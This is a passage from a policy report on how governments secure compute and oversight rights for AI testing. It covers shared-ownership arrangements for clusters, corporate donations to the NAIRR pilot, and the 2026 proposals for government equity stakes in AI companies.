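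The argument for small capacity is convincing for tests of finished models, provided researchers have access to them. It fails for experiments on how frontier models are trained, but even a public cluster ten times larger would be too small for many of these. Letting outside researchers use developers' own compute would be cheaper. If a law had required Anthropic to set aside 1% of the compute it used at the end of 2025, outside researchers would have had about 12,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the capacity of Isambard-AI. Anthropic's models could already run on that hardware. However, Anthropic could watch the experiments, and a government would gain no fallback capacity.

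### From a finding to a change in a model

Someone in government has to be able to understand a finding and judge how serious it is. In the United States that would probably be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. A bill that the House Science Committee approved alongside the CREATE AI Act would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, called the amount insufficient. He proposed $100 million and lifting a cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. According to Roll Call, he withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers.

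Free public compute would be valuable to an agency as small as CAISI. Renting 5,000 chips for 90 days at an assumed $2 per chip-hour would cost $21.6 million, more than the $20 million a year in the bill. But CAISI would still need people to design the tests and interpret the results. NAIRR's 6,000 students could eventually help fill those jobs, though many used NAIRR for coursework or research in other sciences, and AI companies can pay them more.

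Another bill from the same committee session would fund fellowships for people who build, evaluate and govern trustworthy AI, and an amendment added support for independent testing. A third bill would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems, with a national database, according to the House Science Committee.

A voluntary database would help officials learn about flaws, but it wouldn't oblige a developer to fix them. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute can't order a developer to change a model either. A legislature could borrow a rule from the nuclear weapons complex, where the Energy Department has to respond publicly to the Safety Board's recommendations. Developers would have to respond publicly to serious findings that an official tester had confirmed, and a regulator could delay a release until they did. Researchers using a fairly small public cluster could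 then have a real effect on what companies release.

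## Shared ownership and who holds which right

Few governments now try to pay for a leading cluster on their own. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that companies, not the American government, will design and build the biggest new machines. Officials call these arrangements public-private partnerships. Some give the state a say over everything that happens at a site, while others give it little more than rent.

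### Eight rights over one cluster

A contract can give different parties different rights over a cluster. The landowner chooses the tenant. The owner of the chips can sell them, move them or borrow against them, while the operator controls who can log in. Whoever allocates computing time largely determines which models get trained there.

Another right is inspection, which lets its holder enter the site and read its records. Suspension is the right to stop a job or shut a customer out. The right to revenue affects how a party uses the others, because one paid by the chip-hour loses money whenever a run stops. The last right is to keep the machines when the contract expires.

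The rights to allocation, inspection and suspension matter most for oversight, and owning the land or the chips doesn't guarantee any of them. Residual control rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves open, are also split, because each party holds them for its own part of the cluster.

This is why the phrase "public-private partnership" is so uninformative. At the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the American government will keep the land and a company will develop a data centre on it. In Europe, companies will provide the site and the chips, and governments will buy computing time. The US Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses the phrase for a group that coordinates research, not for a cluster. Anthony (2026), in *Public-private partnerships support sovereign AI in Canada*, uses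 it for a company's campus in Waterloo, Ontario, which puts about 10% of its data-centre profits into local entrepreneurs.

### Company machines in government laboratories

President Trump set up the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, by executive order in November 2025. Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, says the programme redirected existing resources and started without extra money. That may help explain why the department wanted companies to pay for machines.

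The US Department of Energy is working with the chip designer AMD on two supercomputers, Lux and Discovery, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. According to a department official in The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), the department hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. The department is working with Nvidia and Oracle on two more, Solstice and Equinox, for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. *Genesis Mission*, a page from Argonne's computing centre (ALCF), describes both as in the early stages of development.

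The government owns both El Capitan and its site. Lockwood describes Lux and Solstice, by contrast, as Oracle cloud supercomputers placed at the laboratories. If Oracle administers them the way it runs the rest of its cloud, the government will control physical access and Oracle will hold the administrator accounts. Officials could then secure the machine room without being able to see what a customer was training.

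The official's outline doesn't specify how computing time is split, who can stop a job, or who keeps the machines at the end. It also doesn't require the companies to test models or to report what they train in their share. That share may well include commercial work, because the partnership model for Solstice includes "industry investments and use cases", according to DBTA's *NVIDIA and Oracle Collaborate on US Department of Energy's Largest AI Supercomputer*. A company with half the time on a machine of that size could train a very large model on a government site.

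Public researchers gain computing time they wouldn't otherwise have, and a national laboratory already controls who enters. Both are benefits, but a laboratory could provide them without learning anything about the risks of a partner's models.

### Private data centres on federal land

The US Department of Energy has also chosen four of its sites for private AI data centres with their own power generation: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River. By October 2025 it had asked companies for proposals at all of them except Paducah (Nuclear News, *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers*, 2025). In July 2026 NNSA, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River (NNSA, 2026). The planned data centre would draw one gigawatt, more than three times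 the power of Colossus in early 2025.

Here the government starts with a single right, title to the land, which it can trade for others. The land could be worth a lot to a developer if it comes with quick approval and a power supply. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) estimate in *The Compute Coalition* that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. If that scales with size, a year's delay at Savannah River would cost about $5 billion. A company that expected to save even part of that sum could accept resident inspectors and still gain substantially from the deal.

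A phased lease also gives the government more than one chance to bargain, because it can hold back the next plot until the company passes an inspection on the last one. Once it has leased all the land, it will have only the rights it wrote into the lease.

Amentum and NNSA were still at the start of negotiations in July and had not settled the important terms, including whether Amentum will run the computing itself or rent the building to someone else. If it sublets to a hyperscaler that then rents chips to a developer, the government's contract will be with a company two steps removed from the developer training the models. Unless the lease also binds subtenants, its safety conditions would apply only to Amentum.

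### Europe's gigafactories

European governments have published much more detailed terms. The EU wants seven "AI gigafactories", which are expected to attract over €30 billion of investment, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*. The legal basis is *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150*. The detailed conditions are in the *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers.

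Four of the sites would eventually have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each and the other three at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. SpaceXAI alone was using about that many at the end of 2025. The first phase would have a minimum of 220,000 across the seven sites, and the second depends on an EU budget that governments haven't yet agreed on.

The regulation allows two kinds of support. The EU can pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and EuroHPC JU then owns that share for at least five years. Or the EU can promise to buy computing time of equivalent value, in which case it owns none of the equipment. Participating countries must at least match the EU's money, so the public share can reach about a third. According to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call, bidders could choose either kind, but the final tender offers only the purchase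 of time.

Buying computing time is a weaker position than owning chips when the contract ends, but it has an advantage while the contract runs. If EuroHPC JU owned some of the chips and handed them to the consortium, it would get their remaining value back as extra computing time, whereas a buyer of time gets nothing back. However, public payments for computing time start only once the site has passed a technical audit and is working, and they continue for five years. A government that had paid for chips at the start would have no such instalments to withhold.

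The regulation grants the more unusual powers, whichever kind of support the EU chooses. Each site will have a public governance body made up of the European Commission and the countries helping to pay for the site. The consortium needs this body's approval before it gives access to foreign entities that raise security or strategic concerns, changes who controls the site, or significantly changes the site's purpose. The body will also monitor what kinds of users the site has. The consortium must screen all end users, including those who reach the chips through a hyperscaler that has rented part of the site. Governments therefore get some say over the whole facility in return for at most about a third of the equipment cost.

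The public partners get much less say over daily operations. The company hosting the site has to send EuroHPC JU an audit report every January, with data on how people used the EU's share of the computing time. For an exceptionally large public job, such as training a big model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to free up the machines, and both sides must agree on the arrangements. An EU agency that urgently needed most of a cluster therefore couldn't take it without the consortium's agreement.

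The tender also lets large commercial customers keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent, and their services may be exempt from the rules that keep data and control in Europe. This could affect much of the capacity. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025) found that only leading AI developers generate enough work to fill such sites, and that Europe has just one, Mistral. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) warns that the sites may depend on the same American technology companies whose dominance they are meant to reduce. A site could meet every condition on European control while an American hyperscaler decided what ran on half of its chips.

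Even the screening is mainly about who the users are and where they come from. The regulation's article on gigafactories imposes no duty to test models for dangerous capabilities and gives nobody an explicit power to halt a training run. Consortia must comply with the EU's AI Act, but that law applies to developers in Europe anyway. The tender mentions safety guardrails and tools for auditing AI systems, but as services a site can sell to its customers.

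The computing time could still help with oversight. Public bodies can use the EU's share free of charge, and EuroHPC JU's board can set special access rules for security projects. The board could reserve time for the Commission's AI Office to test models, though the office would have to get the models from their developers.

The American government may also hold some rights over these sites. Draft contract terms in EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) require consortia that buy American chips to comply with any restrictions the United States places on the chips' use, but the tender calls for sites that are immune from interference through non-EU laws. A European site with Nvidia chips would have trouble meeting both requirements if Washington objected to one of its customers. The draft terms also bar a consortium from moving the chips without public consent.

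Nobody has signed a contract yet. Bidding for the three large sites closed on 3 December 2026, but EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for the other four to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish approving their budgets.

### Subsidised time in India and Canada

India's government subsidises time on chips that private cloud companies own. By late 2025 its IndiaAI Mission had signed up providers with around 38,000 chips, and it pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill. The companies keep the land, the chips and the revenue, while the government chooses who gets the subsidised time.

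In 2025, India's government awarded Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, six months on 4,096 H100s. If each chip ran at 40% of 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and well above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A government that allocates computing on this scale could make independent testing a condition of each large award, even if it owned none of the chips.

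*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) discusses reports that India may also get a small shareholding in Sarvam in return for its support. The shares could earn the government some of Sarvam's profits, but they wouldn't let officials inspect or switch off the chips Sarvam rents.

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, announced in December 2024, funds three kinds of arrangement. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputing, up to C$700 million supports data centres led by companies and other outside groups, and up to C$300 million helps smaller companies buy computing time. The government can set rules directly for the public machines, but under the other two arrangements it has only the rights it writes into each grant.

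Compute can be called "sovereign" even when a foreign company operates it. In an early award, Ottawa promised the Canadian developer Cohere up to C$240 million towards computing at a new data centre in Canada, but the American company CoreWeave would run the centre and make the operator's decisions.

### State-backed companies in the Gulf and China

In the Gulf, state-backed companies often provide the land and capital while American companies provide the expertise. Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt cluster planned for Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42, partly owned by the state investment fund Mubadala, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The division of roles resembles the one planned for Savannah River, except that here the operators are foreign.

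The best-known oversight conditions in the region come from the United States, which owns neither the land nor the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and to Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's state investment fund. Each could buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The detailed licence conditions and the contracts between the companies are confidential, so outsiders can't check how strict the requirements are or who could suspend a customer.

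AI computing centres in China have almost every kind of owner. The state-controlled telecom operators China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom run large ones. Local governments have funded others and give companies vouchers for computing time. Alibaba, Tencent and other private companies own clusters too. Legal ownership is a poor guide to control in China, because officials have many ways to put pressure on a private company.

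China's main checks on models also apply whether the chips belong to a state operator or a private company. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public have had to register their algorithms and undergo a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. In late 2025 the authorities reportedly told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, which helps the country's chip industry but doesn't make models safer.

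### The arrangements side by side

The table uses "unclear" both for confidential terms and for terms that the parties may not have settled.

| Arrangement | Land | Chips | Operator | Computing time | Inspection and suspension | Revenue | End of contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux and Discovery, Oak Ridge | US government | Companies supply them; title unclear | Unclear | Both sides share it | Laboratory controls entry; the rest is unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
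| Savannah River lease | US government | Probably the tenant or its customers | Probably the tenant or its customers | Probably the tenant or its customers | Under negotiation | Probably the tenant, which pays rent | Under negotiation |
| EU gigafactories | Consortium | Consortium | Host chosen by the consortium | Up to about a third for public buyers | Audits, user screening and three public vetoes; no explicit power to halt a run | Consortium | Consortium keeps the chips |
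| IndiaAI | Private providers | Private providers | Private providers | Government chooses subsidised users | Unclear | Private providers | Providers keep the chips |
| Canada, public machines | Public bodies or universities | Public bodies or universities | Public bodies or universities | Public programme | Public owner | Mostly public funding | Public owner keeps the chips |
| Canada, supported private sites | Companies | Companies | Companies | Companies, within the terms of the grant | Depends on the grant | Companies | Companies keep the chips |
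| Stargate UAE | State-backed Emirati companies | Unclear | OpenAI and Oracle | Unclear | US export conditions; the rest is confidential | Confidential | Confidential |
| China, state telecom centres | Mostly state operators | Mostly state operators | Mostly state operators | Operators, with some public vouchers | State, as owner and regulator | Operators | State operators keep the chips |

Suspension is the least developed of the eight rights. A government that owns the chips and runs the machines can stop a job, and one that buys time can stop paying. For most of the shared clusters, it's unclear who could halt another user's training run in an emergency.

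### What the better terms have in common

The strongest terms in the European scheme cover the whole site, not just the part the public pays for. They require the consortium to get consent before it acts, so governments don't have to undo a sale that has already gone through. These terms are also in a published law, so a bidder can't bargain them away in private. The weak terms, such as best efforts for large public computing jobs, let the consortium judge whether it has done enough.

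Timing also matters, because it would be hard for a government to add conditions after handing over everything a company wants. European governments will pay for computing as they receive it, and the American government could release land at Savannah River in stages. India could award computing time in instalments and withhold the next one until a developer had passed a safety test.

Almost none of these arrangements include a condition that depends on what a model can do. A gigafactory would have to turn away an unsuitable foreign user, but it could accept a European developer that had skipped every voluntary safety test. A better contract would require the operator to report very large training runs to a regulator and to suspend them if the regulator ordered it. It would also guarantee official testers a share of the computing time and access to any large model trained at the site. Access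 to the models is the most valuable of these conditions, because testers usually lack it more than they lack chips.

Companies may refuse such conditions, because private investors will provide most of the money for each gigafactory and could build somewhere with fewer conditions. Open Future cites the economist Daniela Gabor's argument that a state that designs its policy around investors' needs loses some of its ability to direct them. This limits what a government can get for a third of the equipment cost, but it could probably get more than the terms in the current tender. A duty to notify a regulator is a very small burden on a company. If the duty were in general law and not just in the contract, a company couldn't avoid it by turning down public money and building elsewhere in the same country.

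### Who answers when something goes wrong

The main objection to shared ownership is that it blurs responsibility. Suppose thieves steal a model from a cluster on federal land. The government hired the guards, a cloud company maintained the software, an investor owned the chips and the developer managed the passwords. Each could blame the others, and each might have spent less on security because it expected the others to catch problems.

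Something like this happened on Britain's railways. In October 2000 a rail broke under a train at Hatfield, north of London, and four people died. Railtrack owned the line, and a contractor, Balfour Beatty, maintained it. It took until 2005 for a court to fine Balfour Beatty and Railtrack's successor for breaking safety law, and prosecutors failed to convict any of the managers they had charged.

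Defenders of partnerships reply that a good contract names one operator and gives the state step-in rights, which let it take over temporarily if the operator fails. The European tender does the first part fairly well. Each consortium must appoint a coordinator under European control and a host, which together have full legal responsibility for the site's "sovereign operation". But a hyperscaler with autonomy over its own section makes many of the decisions there. If a site is spread over several countries, each host answers to the EU only for the EU money it receives, and the consortium's internal agreement divides the other liabilities.

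The regulation's article on gigafactories includes no step-in right. In its FAQ, EuroHPC JU expected penalties or termination if a consortium didn't complete a funded project. Termination would deprive the consortium of a major customer, but the cluster would keep running for its other customers.

Step-in rights can work. In 2018 the British government took over the East Coast rail franchise after its private operator ran into financial trouble, and the trains kept running. The track was already public, leasing companies still owned the trains, and the staff moved to a company the government had ready to take charge. Few governments have anything similar for AI. They would need people who could run tens of thousands of chips on another company's software, and a tenant's models might be useless without the tenant's own engineers.

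Kalash suggests requiring companies that receive public support to keep critical public services running and to place safety documents or essential parts of their systems in escrow, where a third party holds them until they are needed. Escrow would make a takeover more practical, but the third party would also become a target for thieves.

A right to suspend is more useful for preventing harm than a right to step in, because stopping a cluster takes far less skill than running one. The law could also make the operator and the developer jointly liable for a theft or an accident. A victim could then claim the full amount from either company, and the two could divide the cost between themselves afterwards. Each would have a reason to check the other's security in advance.

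Neither rule helps if the government is reluctant to use it. A government that collects rent from a cluster and relies on a third of its computing time would lose the rent and the computing time by shutting it down, which gives officials a reason to wait for more proof.

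## How companies gain influence over the state as customer and shareholder

A government can also become reluctant to act against companies if it depends on them for its researchers' computing power, or if it owns shares in them that fall when a regulator acts. Either can lead to regulatory capture. The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a good case for studying this dependence, because companies donated much of what it offers. Government shareholding became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI proposed giving the US government a stake and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking half of every large American AI company.

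### What companies gave NAIRR

The NAIRR pilot opened in January 2024 with 25 partners outside government, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*. NSF later counted 28. Most are companies, but some are nonprofits, such as the Allen Institute for AI. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* gives the amounts and conditions of the largest gifts. The table adds details from NSF, Microsoft and Lockwood.

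| Partner | Contribution | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million, of which $24 million is computing on its DGX platform | Researchers use Nvidia's own cloud service |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to models | Credits work only on Azure |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 projects | Credits work only on Amazon's cloud |
| Voltage Park (joined later) | One million hours on H100 chips | For research in science, engineering, health, climate and other fields |
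| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in model credits | For research on safety, evaluation and social effects |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | For historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude | For ten researchers working on climate change |
| Groq | Use of its service for running models | Researchers can bring their own models |
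| Allen Institute for AI | Open data, models and software | Open to all |

Among the other partners, the nonprofit EleutherAI offered its experience in training large models, and the health-data company Datavant offered technology for linking medical records without exposing patients' identities.

Companies supplied roughly half of the total. Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that federal agencies would provide tens of millions of dollars over two years and the private sector a similar amount. A more exact share wouldn't mean much, because donors value their gifts at their own prices. Nvidia first offered about 1,000 node-months, according to FedTech (2024). A node has eight chips, so that is about 5.8 million chip-hours, or 333 chips running for two years. If this offering made up the whole $24 million, Nvidia valued each chip-hour at about $4.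 At $2 an hour, the price assumed earlier for renting an H100, the same gift would be worth $12 million.

Nvidia and Microsoft together gave $50 million, a small sum for them but more than NSF's whole five-year award for running the permanent operations centre. The gifts were also temporary. Argonne's computing centre warns users in ALCF's *NAIRR Program* that some resources may leave the pilot over time. Donated services can also need public money. NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center a grant to help researchers use Nvidia's cloud, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*.

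### Does NAIRR strengthen the companies it was meant to balance?

More than two years before NAIRR opened, the research organisations AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) advised the task force planning it against building any shared computing resource. They argued that only the large technology companies could supply enough computing in the near future, so the government would have to license it from them. This would send public money to the companies whose power NAIRR was meant to offset. Those companies also provide the software and tools that researchers work with, so they would shape what counted as normal research. The companies would become harder to regulate as they gained more money and more people came to depend on them.

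AI Now Institute and Data & Society also pointed out that a national commission chaired by Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had recommended the resource. The commission's members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The other main advocate was Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, whose director, John Etchemendy, had said that a public supercomputer centre would be obsolete within a few years and that the innovation was happening in commercial clouds. AI Now and Data & Society wanted the government to pay for fellowships, scholarships and research on AI's social effects, much of which needs little computing. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of AI Now, was still sceptical after the pilot opened, when Marketplace interviewed her for *Who benefits from a national AI program?* (2024).

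Writers from the Stanford institute argued in The Hill that the objection was mistaken. They wanted the government to buy researchers time on commercial clouds while it built public machines for the long term. The pilot's supporters can also cite the hundreds of research teams it has served. According to NSF, many researchers otherwise lack essential AI tools.

AI Now and Data & Society were wrong to expect the pilot to rely only on large companies. The Energy Department's Summit supercomputer was available from the start, and universities also contributed machines. The companies also gave away computing that the critics had expected them to sell. But donations can lead to later sales. At the launch, IBM, which sells computing, called for full funding of NAIRR under the CREATE AI Act. Intel's representative described the pilot as a way to increase the use of AI hardware and software. Microsoft's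 chief scientist, Eric Horvitz, hoped that lessons from the pilot would inform the design of the full programme.

The critics and supporters could both be right, because donated chips can help a researcher who had none and also give the donor influence. NSF's count of research teams doesn't separate those that used donated computing from those that used public machines, so it is hard to tell how many depended on companies.

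### How to tell whether gifts change research

If companies capture researchers by donating computing, the effect would show up first in the topics those researchers choose. An investigator could compare teams that narrowly won donated computing with teams that narrowly missed it, to see whether the winners moved towards large models or the donor's products. Comparing winners with all other researchers would be misleading, because people who already want to work on large models are more likely to apply.

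Softened findings would be a more serious sign of influence. Medical researchers have found that drug trials paid for by manufacturers favour the manufacturer's product more often than independent trials do. Researchers could test for a similar effect in AI by giving reviewers pairs of evaluations of the same model, one by a team with the developer's credits and one by a team without, and hiding which team had the credits.

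A third test is whether donations influence the government itself. It would be good evidence of influence if NSF wrote the permanent programme's technical requirements so that only a donor's cloud could meet them, or if an agency dropped an investigation after a company threatened to withdraw its donation. NSF doesn't regulate AI developers, which limits what a donor could gain from it. But the National Institute of Standards and Technology is also a NAIRR partner, and it houses CAISI, the government's AI testing body.

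AI Now and Data & Society offer mainly historical evidence. They describe how company money, data and computing drew academic computer science towards expensive methods, but don't measure the change. The conditions OpenAI and Anthropic put on their funding are more direct evidence that donors steer research topics, although it's hard to see harm in either case. OpenAI paid for research into the risks of models like its own. Anthropic's gift to climate researchers didn't help outsiders test Claude for dangerous capabilities.

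There is also some evidence against softening, since NSF publicised the research on attacks against AI coding assistants even though several NAIRR donors sell them. One example can't rule out that other researchers avoided awkward subjects, so NSF should bar donors from approving or delaying papers and let reviewers, not donors, choose the topics.

### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's position

Gifts to NAIRR were worth tens of millions of dollars, while the shareholdings proposed in 2026 ranged from billions to trillions. OpenAI was in early talks in July about giving the Trump administration 5% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at the $850 billion valuation in Stan's *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes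 Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a donation of 1% to 5% that OpenAI had discussed with White House officials for more than a year. The shares would start a "Public Wealth Fund" without using taxpayers' money.

Sam Altman's stated reason for giving the government a financial stake is that it is the best way for the public to share in AI's gains. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) reports that he also suggested that the other leading AI companies each give 5%.

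Anthropic's position is less clear. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders writes that Anthropic has proposed "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in A.I." But in June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as sitting out the idea of government stakes. In July, a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Anthropic can consistently support a national fund under a general law while declining to negotiate its own deal with the president.

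Whether the government owns shares in one developer or in all of them matters for oversight. If it owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, any action that held Anthropic back would tend to raise the value of its shares. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models and later lifted them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI's proposal influenced that decision, but if the government had already owned the shares, it would have been very hard to prove that they played no part. Equal stakes in every developer would remove the reason to favour one over another, but the government would still gain from regulating all of them leniently.

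By early October the AI wealth fund was still only one of several ideas in circulation (Cameron, *Silicon Valley Socialism*, 2026). No national fund exists to receive the shares, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says President Trump's February 2025 order couldn't create one (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* notes that the administration has taken stakes in more than a dozen companies without a fund, so the lack of one may not be much of an obstacle.

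### Half of every large AI company

On 18 June 2026, Sanders published the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that would tax any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI. Companies would pay the tax in shares. The bill counts data centres, chips and other computing equipment, advanced robots, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations as AI businesses. It would therefore make the public half-owner of most frontier compute owned by American companies, whereas a stake in OpenAI would include very few chips.

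The "50% tax" requires a company to issue enough new shares to the government that it owns half of all shares afterwards. A company with 100 shares must therefore issue another 100. Issuing only 50 would give the government 50 out of 150, or a third. In general, for a fund to own a fraction f of a company with S existing shares, the company must issue it S × f/(1 − f) new ones. The table applies this formula to a company worth $850 billion, assuming that the tax doesn't change its total value.

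| New shares per 100 existing | Fund's share | Value of the fund's shares | What an existing 10% holding becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 5% | $42.5 billion | 9.5% |
| 50 | 33.3% | $283 billion | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50% | $425 billion | 5% |

The fund's share would stay at half, so if the company later gave 20 new shares to employees, it would have to give the fund another 20. The fund would also get half of each class of shares, so a founder couldn't keep control through a special class with extra votes.

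Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate their AI business completely. Google, for example, would have to move its models, AI chips and AI data centres into a company that did only AI.

### The commission and its votes

Seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent, choosing four from lists submitted by the Senate majority leader and three from lists submitted by the Speaker of the House. They would include representatives of labour and of public safety or national security, and people with experience in AI, privacy and managing public funds. No more than four could belong to the same party. Each would serve five years, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

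Four members of one party would still be a majority of the seven, and the bill sets no voting rule or quorum. It also doesn't provide for commissioners to stay in office until their successors arrive. A commission that needs appointments from a president who may not want it to work can lose most of its members, as the nuclear Safety Board did when it fell to one member out of five.

The commission would cast all the fund's votes and elect as many directors as it could. Sanders expects the public to have as many directors as the other shareholders, and says the government could then block harmful decisions. With half the votes, the fund could block any proposal that needs a majority, but it couldn't pass one if everybody else voted against it. Many shareholders don't vote, however. If only 80% of the other shares voted, the fund would have 50 of every 90 votes cast, or 56%, so in a listed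 company it could decide most proposals on its own.

The fund's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. This is an advantage for safety, because a director could vote for a longer test even if it cost the company billions.

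Another possible obstacle is a clause that forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competition between AI companies. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when directors at rival companies all have the same goals. Strict enforcement, however, might be worse for safety. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes him as wanting the public to be able to slow AI down. If the commission voted to delay new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a court might find that it had coordinated their competition, but delaying only one company's models would give the other an advantage.

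The payments to citizens could pull the commission in the opposite direction. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is more than $1,000 per person. The bill says the payments needn't require the fund to sell shares. If the money came only from dividends, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because the other shareholders would get as much as the fund. Commissioners who had promised safety would then face demands for profit from nearly every voter.

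Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Like the CREATE AI Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

### What a shareholding does to a regulator's incentives

DeHaven objects that the government already buys from AI companies, taxes them and investigates them, and can subsidise or prosecute them, so it can't be neutral if it also owns shares. Kalash, who is friendlier to public stakes, makes the same argument and warns that companies could use them to buy "political indulgence". A company that gave up a few per cent of its shares might avoid an antitrust case or a breakup that would cost it far more. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

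The government's conflict of interest grows with its stake. If a regulator fines a company $1 billion, the company's value should fall by about that much. A government that owns 5% collects the fine but loses $50 million on its shares, for a net gain of $950 million. At 50% it gains $500 million, and at 100% it gains nothing, which is the problem with fining public facilities. A safety delay brings in no money to offset the loss on shares. If a delay cut the value of an $850 billion company by 1%, a 5% owner would lose $425 million and a 50% owner $4.25 billion.

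Even without shares, the government has an interest in AI profits because federal corporation tax takes 21% of taxable profit. A 5% stake adds to this interest. Shares may still influence politicians more than taxes do, because their value is visible every day and depends on a few named companies. A president who has promised that the public will become "very rich" from AI shares has a reason to dislike bad news about those companies.

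American Action Forum argues that companies could also use the government's seat on their boards to ask for rules that keep out new competitors, or to gain an advantage in winning government contracts. In that case, regulation might become stricter rather than more lenient and still serve the companies. For instance, a very expensive licence for training models would do little harm to a company half-owned by the state but could stop a new rival.

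In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend public stakes and argue that critics overlook their civic benefits. An owner with voting rights can influence decisions that a regulator never sees, such as how much a company spends on security. This argument supports a stake with voting rights and board seats much better than it supports the purely financial stake that OpenAI has described.

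### General Motors and Volkswagen

Governments fully owned the public power plants and hospitals in the pollution studies. Two car companies are closer to what OpenAI and Sanders propose, though neither case is conclusive.

The US Treasury owned about 61% of General Motors after its bankruptcy in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches that could cut the engine and disable the airbags. It eventually accepted 124 claims for deaths. The federal car-safety agency had considered an investigation in 2010, while the government was a major owner, and decided against it. The agency had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no shares, and an official inquiry later blamed the agency's poor data analysis and training, so the 2010 decision may not have been leniency towards a company the state owned. GM's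 large penalties came after the government sold its shares, but the recall that exposed the fault also came after the sale.

The German state of Lower Saxony owns about 12% of Volkswagen's capital and 20% of its votes, and the state's premier sits on its supervisory board. In 2015 the premier let Volkswagen check a speech about the company's cheating on emissions tests before giving it to the state parliament. American regulators had exposed the cheating. Lower Saxony had missed it, but so had Germany's federal authorities, which own no part of Volkswagen. In 2018 prosecutors in Lower Saxony fined Volkswagen €1 billion, and the money went to the state. Given its 12% stake, the state lost about €120 million on its shares, for a net gain of about €880 million.

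These cases suggest that a government's stake in a company affects small, discretionary decisions more than the response to an open scandal. Once the public knows about a serious offence, the government has strong reasons to punish the company even if it owns shares in it. An agency's decision not to open an investigation, or an official's decision to show a company a speech, is much harder to see. Most decisions about testing AI models are also less visible.

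### The Intel stake

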